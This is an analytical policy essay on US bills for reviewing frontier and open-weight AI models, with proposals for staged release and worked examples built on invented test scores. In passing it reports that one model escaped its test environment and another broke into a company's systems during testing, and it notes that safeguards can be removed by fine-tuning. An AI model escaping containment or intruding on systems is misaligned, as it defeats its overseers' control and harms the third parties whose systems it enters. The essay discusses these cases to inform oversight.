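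None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the July bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Its sponsors had published a discussion draft seven weeks earlier, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls fast for Congress. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Like the Risky Research Review Act, any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again, in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

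A new law would also need an agency able to carry it out. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the July bill dropped both. Khan sees a similar weakness in the framework OpenAI proposed in June, in which government testing lapses at a deadline. Such a test restrains developers only as far as the testers can keep up with new models, a fault it shares with the drug law of 1938.

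### The case for including open models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has made the strongest public argument for reviewing open-weight models in the same way as closed ones. He wrote in August, when the administration's review framework apparently excluded open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but thinks they should still have to meet safety requirements.

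MacCarthy's main point is that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. He cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot that escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 did break into another company's systems during a test. He sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the same testing just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

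Some people object that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards the reviewers approved. MacCarthy responds that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its outputs. This is true, but he overstates the similarity. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples and close the customer's account, while the developer of an open model can do neither. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

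MacCarthy accepts that the government would need a way to stop people from using models that fail review, and he would apply such a ban to foreign models as well as American ones.

### Vetting before launch

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that every frontier model pass a mandatory review before release. The reviewer would have to determine whether the model is safe to release. Sexton criticises the July FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone, public or private, to make that judgement.

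He is mainly reacting to the June order that took Anthropic's Fable offline. By his account, another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in testing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government issued no order against it. When officials lifted the restrictions on Fable, they did not explain what had changed. A fixed procedure would give developers a standard to meet and make it harder to punish a company the White House dislikes.

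Sexton would have either the government's testing centre or licensed private verifiers review open-weight releases. He says government review could be slow and open to White House interference, while the companies being checked would pay the private verifiers, who would also find it harder to use classified information. Either way, he wants the testing centre's budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, because it would have to set the procedures even if others ran the tests.

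The memo does not discuss open weights, and one of its criteria fits them badly. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. A regulator can reverse a refusal or withdraw permission to offer a model through an API, but it cannot undo the publication of weights.

### Staged release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that a model's degree of openness should depend on careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Their tiers give a reviewer intermediate options between publishing a model and refusing its release. Sexton also favours tiers, with defenders of critical infrastructure getting access to a new model first.

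The government has already tried a short version of this with a closed model. In summer 2026, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at officials' request, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

A staged release that could end in open weights might go through these steps:

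1. Vetted testers retrain the model on the developer's premises to find out what a capable attacker could get from it.
2. Organisations that maintain important software or protect public health use it through an API and fix the weaknesses it reveals.
3. The public uses it through an API while the developer watches for misuse.
4. Selected universities and companies receive the weights under contract.
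5. The developer publishes the weights, if a reviewer finds that the evidence from the earlier steps permits it.

The fourth step, wide sharing under contract, is the hardest to control. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A reviewer should therefore treat this kind of sharing almost like publication.

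Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how likely the early steps are to reveal the danger. Suppose publishing a model's weights immediately would bring benefits of 100, while publishing them six months later would bring 50, because better models will have appeared. API access during the wait would add 20. If the model is dangerous, publishing its weights would do harm of 1,000, and the early steps would reveal the danger 70% of the time.

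| Chance that the model is dangerous | Average net benefit of publishing at once | Average net benefit of staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 67 |
| 4.5% | 55 | 55 |
| 10% | 0 | 37 |

With these invented figures, staging is better if the chance of danger is above about 4.5%. The calculation leaves out harm from misuse of the API during the wait. If the early steps revealed nothing, staging would only delay the release, though it might still give defenders a head start, which Thinking Machines considers important.

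Staged release also requires someone to decide when a model moves to the next step. If the developer decides, it is still assessing its own model, though more slowly and carefully. A reviewer with the power to hold a model at the third step indefinitely would be practicing a form of approval regulation, and people who need their own copy may wait for years.

### Objections and replies

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing AI development would concentrate power in the few companies allowed full use of the strongest models. A licence could also set a condition that no open model can meet. For example, a developer that must be able to shut down every copy of a model cannot publish its weights. California lawmakers addressed this problem in 2024 by limiting the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a safety bill the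 governor later vetoed, to copies under the developer's control.

Careful drafting does not fully answer Howard's objection. A regulator that fears blame for false approvals would see open weights as riskier than an API, and might refuse one open model after another without announcing a ban. A published limit on dangerous abilities and a duty to consider the benefits of openness and give reasons for each refusal would make this harder, but the regulator would still have an incentive to refuse.

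The cost of outside review could also burden small developers more than large ones. A $2 million review would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 20% to that of a $10 million one. A developer that gives its model away may also have no sales to recover the money from. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the July bill for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

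Exempting small companies from outside review would work only if their models are harmless. The government could instead pay for the tests, or require a cheap screening test of every model and a full review only of models whose dangerous abilities come close to those of the best open models. Most small developers would then avoid the cost of a full review. A developer could cheat by running the screening test carelessly, but officials could repeat the test on the published weights and fine the developer.

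Foreign models are harder to regulate. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which some people break but which still make both harder to get.

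How well a ban on hosting would work depends on the model's size. Someone who needs eight specialised chips will often rent them, and the cloud provider can refuse. But Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so a user needs a cloud provider only to run it on a large scale. Cloud providers also do not normally inspect what customers run. They could recognise an exact copy of a banned file fairly easily, but fine-tuning changes the numbers in the file, and finding altered copies would take more intrusive checks on every customer. A ban would therefore keep a dangerous model away from most businesses and casual users, but it would do less to stop a determined group that needs only one copy.

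MacCarthy recognises that facilities outside American jurisdiction are the main gap, and he wants an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if every model, open or closed, had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market. That may work on companies that want American customers, but it gives no protection against a developer that publishes its weights abroad and doesn't care about access to that market.

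If Nvidia is right that a large community examines open models, then openness is a form of outside review. Many more people would examine a model than any agency could employ, but they could start only after its release. The first step of a staged release would let some of them retrain the model while the developer could still decide against a full release, though a few dozen vetted testers will miss things that thousands of users later find. For a model that no reviewer considers close to dangerous, Nvidia's argument is a good reason to publish quickly.

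### One model under each arrangement

Suppose that this time the best open-weight model scores 52 on the earlier imaginary test of help with biological weapons, where a score of 60 is enough for many novices to succeed. An American start-up wants to publish the weights of a new model, which it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model scores 20 with its refusals in place and 56 after worst-case fine-tuning, with a margin of error of 3 points. Suppose also that the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would cover a model of this size, and that the government has set a limit of 55.

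| Arrangement | What happens before release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The start-up compares 56 with 52, or with a limit of its own | Release, unless the start-up stops itself |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Nothing, because the model is below the training threshold | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | The commerce secretary can act only in an emergency | Release |
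| SAFE AI Act, later | Government evaluators test the model against the limit | Depends on who carries the burden of proof |
| MONITOR Act | A private verifier tests the model, and the government must approve it | Refusal, if the start-up carries the burden of proof |

The true score could be anywhere from 53 to 59, so the start-up can't show that the score is below the limit and the government can't show that it is above. The start-up would probably lose under the MONITOR Act for that reason. Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on whether the secretary had to prove the danger or could rely on the start-up's failure to disprove it. If the testers left the refusals in place, the model would score 20 and pass easily under either bill.

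Now suppose the developer is one of the largest companies and used 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would already be monitoring the company and could advise it to wait, and the regulator could order an extra assessment. The company could still publish unless the commerce secretary stopped it, which would require finding an imminent catastrophic risk in a model 4 points stronger than one that anyone can download. The company could point out that help with a weapon counts under the bill only if it is "not publicly available", and that the older model already provides most of that help. The secretary could cite another clause, which excuses information available elsewhere only if the other source is not itself an AI model, so that developers can't use each release to excuse the next.

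If researchers discover six months after publication that a new fine-tuning method raises the model's score to 63, the secretary can order the company to stop distributing the model and ask Hugging Face and the cloud providers to remove it. But people who already have the weights can still apply the new method. If the developer is in China, the government can pressure hosting sites and cloud providers, but it may have had no chance to test the model before release.
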